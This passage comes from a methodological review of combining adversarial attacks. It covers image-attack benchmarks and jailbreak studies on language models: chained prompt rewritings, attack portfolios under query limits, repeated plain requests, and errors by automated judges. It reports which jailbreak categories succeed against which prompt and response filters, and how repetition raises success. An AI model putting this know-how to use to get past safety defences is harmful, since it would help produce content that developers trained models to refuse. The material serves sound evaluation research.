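| Loss function | None | 224 of 472 |
| Norm that shapes each step | l∞ | 163 of 205 |
| Saliency map | None | 131 of 187 |
| Change of variables | Off | 86 of 86 |
| Random start | On | 51 of 83 |

The same pairs of attacks appear under many conditions, so the comparisons overlap heavily and these totals are not independent evidence. Some statistically significant differences are also small. Without the change of variables, cross-entropy beat the CW loss in only 61% of pairs, yet the difference was easily significant.

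DLR did surprisingly badly. Cross-entropy won 161 of the 472 loss comparisons and CW won 87, which leaves none for DLR. But the strongest l0 attack on MNIST used DLR, so a part that loses on average can still belong to the best attack. (On a two-class dataset such as the website one, the original DLR formula can't even be computed, because it needs a third logit.)

On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of pairs, compared with about 51% on ordinary models. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that an attack does well when it uses the loss the model was trained on. Croce and Hein instead found that targeted APGD on DLR beat APGD on cross-entropy on nearly all their adversarially trained models. But they aimed DLR at each wrong class in turn and tested at one perturbation limit, while Sheatsley and colleagues used untargeted attacks and averaged over the whole curve.

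These results strongly support trying several attacks before choosing one. They are much weaker evidence on whether to pool attacks, because neither the rankings nor the Pareto Ensemble Attack records which images each attack succeeded on.

### AttackBench pools results image by image

The reference in AttackBench (Cinà et al.) is an ensemble built from the smallest successful change found for each image, so the gap between it and the best single attack includes the benefit of combining complementary attacks.

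Their optimality score compares the areas under two curves of robust accuracy against perturbation size:

$$\text{optimality}(a) = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \mathrm{area}(a)}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \mathrm{area}(a^{*})}$$

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, a* is the reference, and ε₀ is the smallest perturbation limit at which the reference fools the model on every image. An attack that finds no adversarial examples should score 0, and one that matches the reference on every image scores 1, or 100%.

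The score is not a success rate. The area is the average size of the smallest change found, with images that the model already misclassified counted as zero. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 2, so that ρε₀ is 1.8. If the area is 0.7 for the attack and 0.6 for the reference, the score is (1.8 − 0.7)/(1.8 − 0.6), or about 92%, but the attack needs changes about 17% larger on average than the reference does.

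Cinà and colleagues tested five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The table gives the leading attack's average score and, for CIFAR-10, the average score from using the best attack for each model.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 leader | Score | Best attack for each model | ImageNet leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | 98.4 | σ-zero | 99.8 |
| l1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | about 94 | APGD | 98.0 |
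| l2 | DDN and APGD | 92.9 | 96.0 | DDN | at least 98.1 |
| l∞ | Targeted APGD | 97.6 | 98.4 | Targeted APGD | 99.2 |

Under l0, one attack, σ-zero, was the best throughout. It led either on all nine models or on average across them, and on each of the five CIFAR-10 models. Cinà and several co-authors designed it for that norm. The next-best l0 attack on CIFAR-10 scored only 85.3.

Under l2, choosing the right attack for each CIFAR-10 model would close about 43% of the gap between DDN and the reference. Most of the gap comes from two unusual models. DDN scored 83.2 on one with the k-winners-take-all defence and 88.7 on one with a certified defence, which mathematically guarantees some robustness. It scored between 96.6 and 98.0 on the other three. A version of APGD scored 95.8 on the k-winners-take-all model, so switching attacks would remove much of DDN's shortfall there. On the certified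 model, DDN was already the best of the 42 implementations, and its 11-point shortfall is the best evidence in AttackBench that different attacks succeed on different images.

In Sheatsley and colleagues' threat model, a faster attack can outrank one that scores slightly higher. On ImageNet under l1, APGD scored 98.0 in 1,086 seconds, while PDPGD scored 97.3 in 339 seconds.

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks keep the size of the gradient from determining the size of the step, and none uses a fixed step size. Few use Adam, the optimiser that did best in Sheatsley and colleagues' comparisons.

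### Differences between versions of the same attack

Implementation quality explains some of the largest differences in AttackBench. On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9 under l2 and 97.0 under l∞, while the original code scored 36.2 and 39.1. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used DLR, but they didn't run both with the same loss to confirm the cause. On one CIFAR-10 model under l2, the Basic Iterative Method scored 95.0 in one library and 0.7 in another. These gaps are unrelated to combining attacks, and they are many times larger than the gap between a leading attack and the reference.

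Some of these differences come from how the code uses its budget. Certain versions of FAB and CW compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step when one would be enough, so they get fewer steps under a cap on passes. Other versions crash, such as an implementation of DeepFool that fails on certain class labels.

An ensemble can hide such faults because a working attack makes up for a broken one. Its apparent gain over a single attack may therefore only make up for a fault that the evaluator could have fixed by switching libraries. Sheatsley and colleagues avoid differences between libraries by running all 576 attacks in one framework, but a mistake in a shared part would affect every attack that uses it.

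AttackBench's scores for failed attacks should also be treated with caution. One version of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward passes on a CIFAR-10 model, and was counted as succeeding on 10.1% of images, presumably those the model already misclassified. AttackBench gives it an optimality of about 62, although the formula implies 0. This problem is unlikely to affect the leading attacks, since they eventually succeed on all or nearly all images.

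### How much room an ensemble has

The gap between the leading attack and AttackBench's reference is the most that the other attacks in the pool could add to it. An ensemble that passes the equal-budget test would usually add less. Under l∞ on CIFAR-10, the reference gains 2.4 points over targeted APGD, but it pools 33 implementations that each had the full budget. The pool also includes several versions of some attacks, and where these use random starts, part of the gap may come from extra restarts.

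The test may also understate what APGD can do alone. APGD works at a fixed perturbation limit, so Cinà and colleagues run it at ten limits, with about 100 steps each, to search for the smallest one at which it succeeds. An evaluator who cares about only one limit could spend all 1,000 steps there.

A gap in optimality doesn't translate into a fixed gap in robust accuracy. In Scionis and colleagues' l2 tests, a greedy ensemble scored 3.2 points higher in optimality than AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model by Rade and colleagues, but lowered robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit only from 65.7% to 65.3%. On an ImageNet model by Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues, optimality differed by 4.8 points and robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Much of an ensemble's advantage can lie at perturbation sizes that a standard evaluation doesn't test.

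Scionis and colleagues also show how quickly the returns from a larger budget diminish. Their full l∞ pool contains roughly 60 runs of up to 1,000 passes each. On models they hadn't used to build the ensembles, 4,000 passes reached an average optimality of 99.29%, and tripling the budget raised it only to 99.57%. Under l1, the same increase raised the average from 97.83% to 98.94%, so additional attacks and restarts help more for norms where the existing attacks are weaker.

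These references come only from gradient attacks, so they may be too weak on models that mask their gradients. On Croce and Hein's k-winners-take-all model, for example, Square Attack fooled many more images than any of AutoAttack's gradient attacks did. An attack could nearly match a gradient-only reference on such a model and still miss many adversarial examples. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

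## Two-step chains of prompt changes against language models

The chains described so far alter images, usually within a numerical limit. Researchers also chain attacks on language models, the systems behind chatbots, by rewriting the text of a prompt in several steps. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce harmful output that developers trained it to refuse. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, measured how often two rewritings in sequence work better than either one alone. The pairs seldom worked better, and problems with the comparison make some of the reported gains doubtful.

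### Twelve transformations and 132 ordered pairs

Bugnot and colleagues built 12 simple transformations, which reword, reframe or disguise a request in ways known from earlier jailbreak studies. Each transformation is a call to a language model with instructions on how to rewrite its input. In a chain, the second call receives only the output of the first. Order matters, so the 12 transformations give 12 × 11 = 132 pairs.

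The researchers applied every transformation and every pair to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. They tested three models: deepseek-chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Language models acting as judges scored the responses. One judge decided whether a response was unsafe, and another decided whether it fulfilled the original request. An attack succeeded only if the response met both conditions.

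The table gives the success rates of the single transformations in per cent.

| | deepseek-chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 11.9 | 14.8 | 7.0 |
| Strongest | 63.1 | 69.9 | 46.6 |
| Second strongest | 16.3 | 24.4 | 13.9 |
| Average without the strongest | 7.3 | 9.8 | 3.4 |

The same transformation is the strongest on all three models and accounts for about 40% to 55% of each model's average. The other 11 are mostly weak, which suits the study's purpose. Bugnot and colleagues wanted to know whether weak attacks reinforce each other, so they chose models that block direct requests but not every simple jailbreak.

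### The two tests a chain must pass

The first test is persistence, which Bugnot and colleagues call completeness. Both transformations must still be detectable in the final prompt. If the second rewriting removes every trace of the first, the chain has become a single attack, and its success is not evidence about combining the two. A language model used as a classifier checks for each transformation separately.

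The second test, called validity, requires the chain to succeed more often than each of its transformations does alone. For a chain that applies A and then B, the condition is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A \to B \mid C_{AB}) > \max\big(\mathrm{ASR}(A),\, \mathrm{ASR}(B)\big)$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and C_AB is the set of requests on which both changes persist. The left side covers only those requests, while both rates on the right cover all 520.

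The maximum on the right matters because comparing the chain with only the weaker transformation can make a combination look useful when it actually weakens the attack. Suppose A succeeds on 6% of requests, B on 60%, and the chain on 40%. The chain beats A by 34 points but falls 20 points short of B alone.

The strongest transformation appears in 22 of the 132 pairs. When it came second, several chains did much better than their first transformation alone, but they consistently did worse than the strongest transformation alone. Reversing the order generally lowered success further. Measuring only the improvement over the first step would have shown many gains that came entirely from the second.

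Even the stricter test doesn't compare a chain with the best single attack in the pool. On deepseek-chat, two transformations succeed on 2.9% and 4.0% of requests. A chain of those two would pass the test with a 5% success rate, even though another transformation in the pool succeeds on 63.1%. The test can detect an interaction between two weak attacks, but an attacker who can send only one prompt would do better with the strongest single transformation.

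### How one rewriting interferes with another

The changes in a chain of image attacks add up, but a text transformation can rewrite its entire input. Nothing requires the second step to preserve the first step's changes, so it may remove an unusual feature that the first step introduced. The first step can also produce text that the second can't transform, so the second step has no effect.

Order matters because a change to the form of the text may survive if it comes last but prevent further rewriting if it comes first. Bugnot and colleagues found that chains beginning with changes to the format or characters often produced almost no prompts in which both changes persisted. Changes to the meaning or framing of a request were more compatible with a second step. The most compatible transformation persisted alongside its partner in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average. For the median pair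 on deepseek-chat, both changes persisted in only 134 prompts, about a quarter.

However, a chain can fail even when both changes persist in the prompt. In one group of chains, both changes persisted in an average of 338 prompts, but the models still refused, and the average success rate was only 0.76%.

The persistence figures are approximate. In a test on 266 chained prompts, the classifiers agreed with human labels 91.67% of the time on average. Each chain depends on two of these decisions, so if their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong on about 16% of prompts. Some requests would then be wrongly included in the comparison and others wrongly excluded.

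### Few pairs pass both tests

Only 5% to 14% of the ordered pairs passed both tests, depending on the model. That is about 7 to 18 of the 132. Some pairs passed on two models and failed on the third, and Bugnot and colleagues report that no pair improved on all three. (One of their tables appears to show a gain on all three models for one pair, but the text suggests that this gain is only over the weaker transformation.)

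These percentages depend on a cutoff. For each model, Bugnot and colleagues dropped every pair with fewer surviving prompts than the median, to avoid judging a chain on a handful of cases, so about half of the pairs could not pass. Of the roughly 66 that remained, about 11% to 27% passed.

The median cutoff also explains the paper's conclusion that roughly half of all pairs fail to preserve both transformations. It would exclude about half of the pairs even if every pair had preserved both changes in at least 400 prompts. The median pair's count of 134 on deepseek-chat is better evidence of interference because it doesn't depend on the cutoff.

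The lack of a pair that works on all three models is also weaker evidence than it seems for Bugnot and colleagues' conclusion that successful chains depend on how each model was trained for safety. So few pairs passed on each model that, if each model's passes were scattered at random among the same 66 pairs, the expected number passing on all three would be about 0.5 at most. Real differences between the models could explain the result, but random variation would usually produce it too.

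Some of the differences may come from the prompts instead. Persistence is a property of the prompt alone, yet Bugnot and colleagues count it separately for each target model, which suggests that they may have generated new rewritings for each one. The rewriting model's output varies from run to run, so the same pair of transformations could have produced better prompts for one target than for another.

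### The chain and the baseline cover different requests

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the comparison, because the two figures measure different things.

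The chain study has a similar problem. The chain's success rate covers only the requests on which both changes persisted, while each single transformation's rate covers all 520. If those requests are easier than the rest, they raise the chain's rate even if combining attacks doesn't help.

Suppose both changes persist on 150 of 520 requests, and the target model is more likely to answer those 150 than the rest. Transformation A alone succeeds on 45 of the 150 and on 7 of the other 370, or 52 in total. The chain succeeds on 30 of the 150.

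| Requests compared | A alone | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| As in the study: all 520 for A, 150 for the chain | 10% | 20% |
| The same 150 for both | 30% | 20% |

If B does no better than A, the chain passes the study's test with twice the success rate of its better component. The chain does 10 points worse on the same requests.

This could happen if the rewriting model sometimes refuses. It would probably refuse the most harmful requests most often, which the target is also most likely to refuse. Such requests would drop out of the chain's rate but remain as failures in the single transformation's rate. The bias could also go the other way if the changes persisted mainly on requests that the target resists. Bugnot and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning on persistence can cause selection bias, but their median cutoff deals only with small samples, so a pair with 400 surviving prompts can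 still have an unrepresentative set.

An evaluator could fix this without new queries to the target by recalculating each single transformation's success on only the requests where the chain's changes persisted. Comparing those rates with the chain's would measure how the two changes interact. The evaluator could also compare success on all 520 requests, including those where one change disappeared, to measure how useful the chain is to an attacker who runs it on every request.

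### Small gains and many comparisons

A chain passes if its success rate is higher than its better component's by any amount. For example, two transformations succeed on 2.9% and 4.0% of requests on deepseek-chat. If both changes persisted on 135 prompts, just above the cutoff, a chain of the two would need at least six successes to pass.

Bugnot and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals. If a chain and its better component both succeed about 10% of the time, and the chain's rate comes from 135 prompts, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. A gain of less than about 6 points could therefore easily be chance. This rough estimate treats the two samples as independent. A comparison on matched requests could detect smaller gains.

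Testing 66 pairs per model makes the problem worse, because a few would probably clear an ordinary significance threshold by luck even if no chain were better than its components. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for multiple comparisons, would raise the required gain in this example to nearly 10 points. Bugnot and colleagues don't correct for the number of comparisons or retest the winning pairs on new requests.

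A chain that was as effective as its better component would pass about half the time. If 20 of the 66 chains were like this and the rest were worse, about 10 would pass, which is within the study's range of 7 to 18. So chance could account for many of the reported successes. But if all 66 chains were as good as their better components, about 33 should have passed. The low number suggests that most chains are worse, unless the surviving requests were unusually hard. The study gives better evidence that naive chaining usually fails than that any particular pair works.

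### Errors by the automated judges

Judges can also create a difference between two attacks that are equally effective. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a single transformation and a chain both have a true success rate of 5%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes for both. If it wrongly counts 1% of the single transformation's failures and 4% of the chain's, the measured rates will be about 5.5% and 8.3%. The chain would appear to be half as effective again.

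A judge's errors could plausibly differ in this way, because a heavily rewritten prompt may confuse the target and produce strange responses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that such responses can lead judges to count failed attacks as successes. They recommend measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each attack method.

Bugnot and colleagues tested their safety judge on 10,798 labelled outputs from another dataset, where it was 94.35% accurate. Its overall error rate of nearly 6% is higher than the success rates of nine of the 12 single transformations on GPT-4 Turbo. Requiring a second judge to agree should remove many false successes, but they don't report that judge's accuracy, or how accurate either judge is on responses to chained prompts.

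In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their judges more directly, against human labels for 600 of their own jailbreak attempts. The judges counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Errors of this size matter most when two success rates are low and close together, as they are for most of the chains.

Judge errors can reverse a ranking. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives. That attack makes many attempts and needs the judge to rate only one as successful, so the judge has many chances to err. Bugnot and colleagues' scoring formula counts one response per prompt, so their study avoids that source of inflation. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) argues more generally that reported success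 can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

### Equal queries, but not equal work

This comparison is fairer in one respect than most of those on images, because a chain and a single transformation each use one query to the target model. A chain therefore can't do better merely by having more attempts, as an ensemble can.

The chain needs a second rewriting call, and an attacker who wanted only prompts with both changes intact would also need the two persistence checks. These extra calls don't go to the target, so they matter only if the budget includes all computation.

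Finding a good pair by testing all 132 on 520 requests takes 68,640 prompts per model, compared with 6,240 for the 12 single transformations. The best pair would probably do a little worse on new requests, as with the best of the 576 attacks.

### Longer chains, feedback and newer models

Bugnot and colleagues deliberately tested a simple attacker who applies two fixed steps and never adjusts them after a refusal. They describe the results as a lower bound on the threat from combined jailbreaks, and a more capable attacker could choose later steps based on the model's responses or find a useful chain of three. But the true share of two-step pairs that help could be lower than the reported 5% to 14%, since selection, chance and judge errors could all have raised that figure.

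The results may not carry over to current models either. All three targets are old by 2026 standards, and newer systems often have better safety training and separate filters, which might make weak chains fail more often. On the other hand, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable models lose less performance under complex jailbreaks. A chain that made an older model's answers too poor to be useful might therefore still get useful answers from a newer one.

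No replication on newer models seems to have appeared. The nearest evidence comes from Timm and colleagues, in tests by the research organisation FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a pool of 67 techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500 from the same pool. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five high-risk subject areas.

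| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These counts show that combined attacks can still work on some current models. Timm and colleagues say that jailbreaks often become more effective in combination, but the counts can't confirm this because they include no baseline for the same techniques used alone. The combinations they tested also differ from Bugnot and colleagues' chains, because most of the techniques sit side by side in the input instead of rewriting each other's output. Timm and colleagues allowed at most one transformation of the text or its format in each jailbreak, because chaining transformations tends to produce prompts that the model can't parse. That agrees with the interference in the earlier study.

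They also estimated each technique's effect by comparing the random combinations that included it with those that didn't. Some techniques made almost no difference or lowered the success rate. The expert had left out several of these and relied on techniques that helped on average.

How the combinations are chosen seems to matter a great deal. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An older study, *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (2024), also found that a randomly chosen composition was on average only about as effective as a single transformation. Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, including many that an experienced attacker would never try, so their low pass rate is a better measure of indiscriminate chaining than of carefully chosen chains.

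## Portfolios of attacks on language models under a query limit

An attacker who chains prompt changes sends the target one prompt per request. An attacker who can send several prompts may instead use a different attack for each. This section calls such an ensemble a portfolio, because the attacker has to divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks. A language model usually samples its answers at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt on the next try. A portfolio of k attacks therefore has to beat k tries of the best single attack.

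### When a different attack is the better second try

Suppose attack A succeeds with probability 0.4 on every request and attack B with probability 0.3. Trying A twice succeeds on 1 − 0.6² = 64% of requests, while trying A and then B succeeds on 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%. The portfolio beats one try of A by 18 percentage points but loses to two tries of A by 6.

Now suppose A succeeds with probability 0.8 on half of the requests and never on the other half, while B succeeds with probability 0.5 on that other half and never on the first. A still averages 40%, and B averages 25%. Trying A twice now gives 48%, because the second try only helps on requests where A already does well. Trying A and then B gives 65%.

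If a(x) and b(x) are the two attacks' chances of success on request x, and the tries are independent, the portfolio's advantage over two tries of A is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-a(x))\,(b(x)-a(x))\big]$$

The first factor gives more weight to requests on which A is likely to fail. The result is 0.6 × (−0.1) = −6 points in the first case and +17 points in the second. The two averages alone don't determine the result, just as the separate success rates of two image attacks don't determine their combined success rate.

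Choosing an attack for each request can do better still. In the second case, an attacker who knew which half each request belonged to could use both tries on the right attack, succeeding on 96% of one half and 75% of the other, or 85.5% overall. A perfect selector can beat the ensemble when the target is random, because it wastes no tries on the wrong attack, but could only match it if the target were deterministic.

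### The best single attack depends on the number of tries

Attack A in the second case can never succeed on more than half of the requests. An attack that succeeds with probability 0.1 on every request has a success rate of 10% after one try, compared with A's 40%, but it overtakes A on the seventh try, when it reaches 52%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found such a reversal between two published attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. The attack that did worse on a single try had the higher success rate after 15 tries. A baseline chosen from single-try results may therefore not be the strongest attack when more tries are allowed.

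To predict how success grows, they assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of requests that survive N tries is then

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

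where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large N, α determines how quickly the survivors disappear. If 40% of requests survive 100 tries, an attack with α = 0.5 leaves 20% after 400 tries, and one with α = 0.1 leaves about 35%. A small α means that the attack has almost no chance on many requests, and those are the requests where a different attack may help.

Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. This could reduce the number of tries needed to estimate the single-attack baseline. But their prediction model implies that every request eventually succeeds, so its predictions would be too high for requests where an attack has no chance.

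### Repeating the plain request

The simplest baseline uses no jailbreak and sends the harmful request, unaltered, as many times as the budget allows. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this can matter. They re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an established attack. The first figure allowed 392 responses per request and counted any success, while the second came from a single response. A request with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. (The established attack had also used 500 optimisation steps to build each prompt, so counting only its one response understates its budget.)

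Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with settings that made its answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of that study's 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Many of the requests were also barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of ten requests in one category a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test.

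In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran the same kind of baseline on six models with 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of plain requests that succeeded at least once.

| Tries | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 32.9 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 31.7 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 58 | 4 | 16 | 46 | 7 | 5 | 22.7 |
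| 15 | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 | 30.0 |
| 36 | 94 | 9 | 26 | 63 | 8 | 6 | 34.3 |
| 80 | 98 | 9 | 27 | 67 | 11 | 9 | 36.8 |

Llama 2 complied with 9% of requests after 80 tries in this test and 83% after 50 tries in the other. The tests used different requests, judges and levels of randomness in the answers, so a repeated-request baseline from one study can't be applied to another.

The table also shows that nearly all the successes on GPT-4o come from a few requests. If every request had the same 4.6% chance per try, 80 tries would succeed on about 98% of requests, but they succeeded on only 11%. Luo and Han suggest that some of these few requests may no longer break the developers' rules. Repeating the plain request soon stops helping on such a model, so a different attack could still add successes.

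### CASCADE's rules for a fair comparison

Luo and Han's main subject is defence. They test 19 attacks and 15 defences to find out which defences work well together. Their definition of success suits portfolios, because it puts repeated tries and different versions of an attack under one limit:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{q} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\;\max_{n,\,v}\; I(Q_{d,n,v})$$

D is the set of requests, and I is 1 if the judge counts try n of version v as a success on request d. All tries of all versions together may use at most q queries to the target, so an attack with more versions can try each one fewer times. With 36 queries, an attack with nine versions can try each one four times, while an attack with three versions can try each 12 times.

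Luo and Han add several fairness rules. Attackers can't see inside the model or hold a conversation with it. Attacks in the same category get the same number of queries: 5 for templates that dictate a style of answer or a persona, 15 for prompts optimised on another model, 36 for templates that disguise the request, and 80 for attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. These limits stay the same when the model is defended. Defences have to preserve the quality of ordinary answers and can't be chosen on security alone.

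At these limits, all 19 attacks beat the repeated plain request on average over the six models. In the 114 comparisons on individual models, the attack did worse than the plain request 30 times, 12 of them on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han attribute the poor results of the persona templates on newer models to safety training against familiar personas.

Repetition also made some real attacks much more successful. One attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4 in 11.9% of single tries, but on 44% of requests within 15 tries. A portfolio of 15 different attacks would have to succeed on more than 44% of requests to beat repeating that one.

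The rules don't equalise queries between categories, so they can't show whether the best 80-query attack beats the best 36-query one. Luo and Han also pool only versions of the same attack, so their results can't directly measure a mixed portfolio's success, but they do put an upper bound on how much one could gain.

### How the strongest attack changes with the defence

Luo and Han chose five attacks to represent the categories and tested them against defended versions of Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The defences filter prompts before they reach the model, add safety text to the prompt, or filter the model's responses. On both models, an attack that uses a language model to write its prompts was the strongest against 11 of 12 sets of prompt filters, and a disguise template was the strongest against all 13 sets of response filters.

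The next table gives those two attacks' success rates in per cent, with Vicuna first and GPT-3.5 second.

| Defence | Model-written prompts (80 queries) | Disguise template (36 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| Three prompt filters | 16 / 26 | 6 / 7 |
| Three response filters | 4 / 2 | 53 / 51 |
| Two prompt filters, a safety reminder and three response filters | 5 / 7 | 5 / 6 |

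An evaluator who tested response filters only with the model-written attack would underestimate the risk by 49 points on both models. Extra queries can't explain the template's lead against these filters, because it had fewer than half as many as the model-written attack. Against the three prompt filters, the larger query budget may explain most of the model-written attack's lead. A single run of that attack takes 20 queries and averages 4.5% on Vicuna and 8.5% on GPT-3.5, about the same as the template's results after 36 queries.

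Pooling all five attacks would add less than choosing the right one. The pooled success rate can be at most the sum of the individual rates, and it reaches that only if no two attacks succeed on the same request. Against the three response filters, the other four attacks could add at most 15 points to the template on Vicuna and 12 on GPT-3.5, and they would take another 115 queries per request. Against the three prompt filters, pooling could add at most 6 points to the best attack on Vicuna and 7 on GPT-3.5. Most of AutoAttack's gains also came from having the right attack in the pool.

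The same reversal appeared on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 requests from another benchmark. Against two prompt filters, the model-written attack succeeded on 57% of requests and the template on 14%. Against two prompt filters, a safety reminder and three response filters together, the model-written attack succeeded on 0% and the template on 16.5%.

Luo and Han did not adapt these attacks to the defences. They chose attacks that succeeded on undefended models, and acknowledge that they may have missed some suited to a particular defence. In pilot runs on the most advanced proprietary models, success rates were close to zero, so the results are weak evidence about those systems.

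### How success and cost vary between models

*HarmBench*, a 2024 benchmark by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, found that no attack worked on all models. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The attack that led or tied for the lead on six models scored 0% on three of the other four. The attack with the highest average, about 66%, scored 0% on one model.

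Using the best attack for each model would raise the average to 85.8%, a gain of 19 points from selection alone. That figure is slightly optimistic because the same results were used to choose the attacks and to score them. It also isn't adjusted for the number of queries, which Xu and colleagues didn't keep equal across attacks.

On a Llama 3 model, the most successful attack had a 97% success rate and used about 444,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per request. Another had a 57.5% success rate and used 889 tokens. A query limit would not account for much of the difference in token use, because many of the tokens may go to preparing prompts or to a helper model. An attacker could run the second attack about 500 times with the tokens used in one run of the first, though repeats would help only if the results varied.

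Xu and colleagues also measured that variation by running each attack ten times on 12 questions, and they reported a spread for each question. The values match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results, so a spread of zero means all ten tries succeeded or all ten failed. By this reading, 88 of the 156 combinations of attack and question gave the same result every time. Repeating the attack did not help in those cases, and only a different attack could have turned a failure into a success.

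The attack with the highest average success was an exception. Its results varied on all 12 questions, meaning it succeeded at least once on each within ten tries, and no portfolio could have improved on that. Xu and colleagues treat variation as a weakness because it makes the attack unreliable, but it can help an attacker who has ten tries. Twelve questions are too few to show that this holds more widely.

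In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) chose among 70 attacks on 15 open-weight models. They reported higher average success than the strongest single attacks, reaching 97% with five attacks per request. Part of the gain could come from using a different attack for each model, because the single attacks were the strongest on average across the models. Choosing the attacks also took 9,036 queries per model before a test on 1,239 requests. The success rate doesn't account for these queries, which add about seven for each test request.

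Another problem with the 97% figure is that it compares five attacks with one. Repeating the best attack five times would not have helped, because the models in that study answered deterministically. A fairer baseline would be a fixed set of five attacks, chosen for each model using separate requests.

### Judge errors add up over many tries

When any one success counts, every extra try gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If it wrongly accepts a share f of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, a request that never truly succeeds will still count as a success after k tries with probability

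$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Timm and colleagues' judges wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attempts. If such errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 11% after five tries and 84% after 80. But on Claude Sonnet 4, 91 of Luo and Han's 100 plain requests produced no counted success in 80 tries, so errors must be rarer or more clustered than this when the model refuses.

A judge can measure an attack's single-try success rate accurately and still be badly wrong about its success rate over many tries. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on 10% of requests and never on the rest, so its true single-try rate is 5%. A judge that recognises 81% of real successes and wrongly accepts 1% of failures will also report 5%, because its errors cancel out. After 20 tries, the true rate is 10%, but the judge will report about 26%. A request counts as a success once the judge accepts any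 try, so more tries make up for the successes it missed but add false ones.

This limits what the usual accuracy checks can prove. Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels and found that the judges' overall success rates differed from the human-labelled rate by anywhere from 0.34 points for the best judge to nearly 12 for one of the others. Even a small difference could hide false successes and false failures that cancel out in the single-try success rate. Luo and Han's judge agreed with human labels on 82% of responses from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. They deliberately included experiments with doubtful labels, so the judge's usual accuracy may be higher, but they don't report false successes separately.

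Judge errors can also favour a portfolio over repeats of one attack. If one attack in the portfolio often produces the strange answers that mislead judges, its false successes count towards the portfolio's total along with its real ones. A greedy search like AutoAE's would make this worse, because it selects attacks that succeed where all the others have failed. As the real successes run out, a growing share of the apparent new ones will be judge errors.

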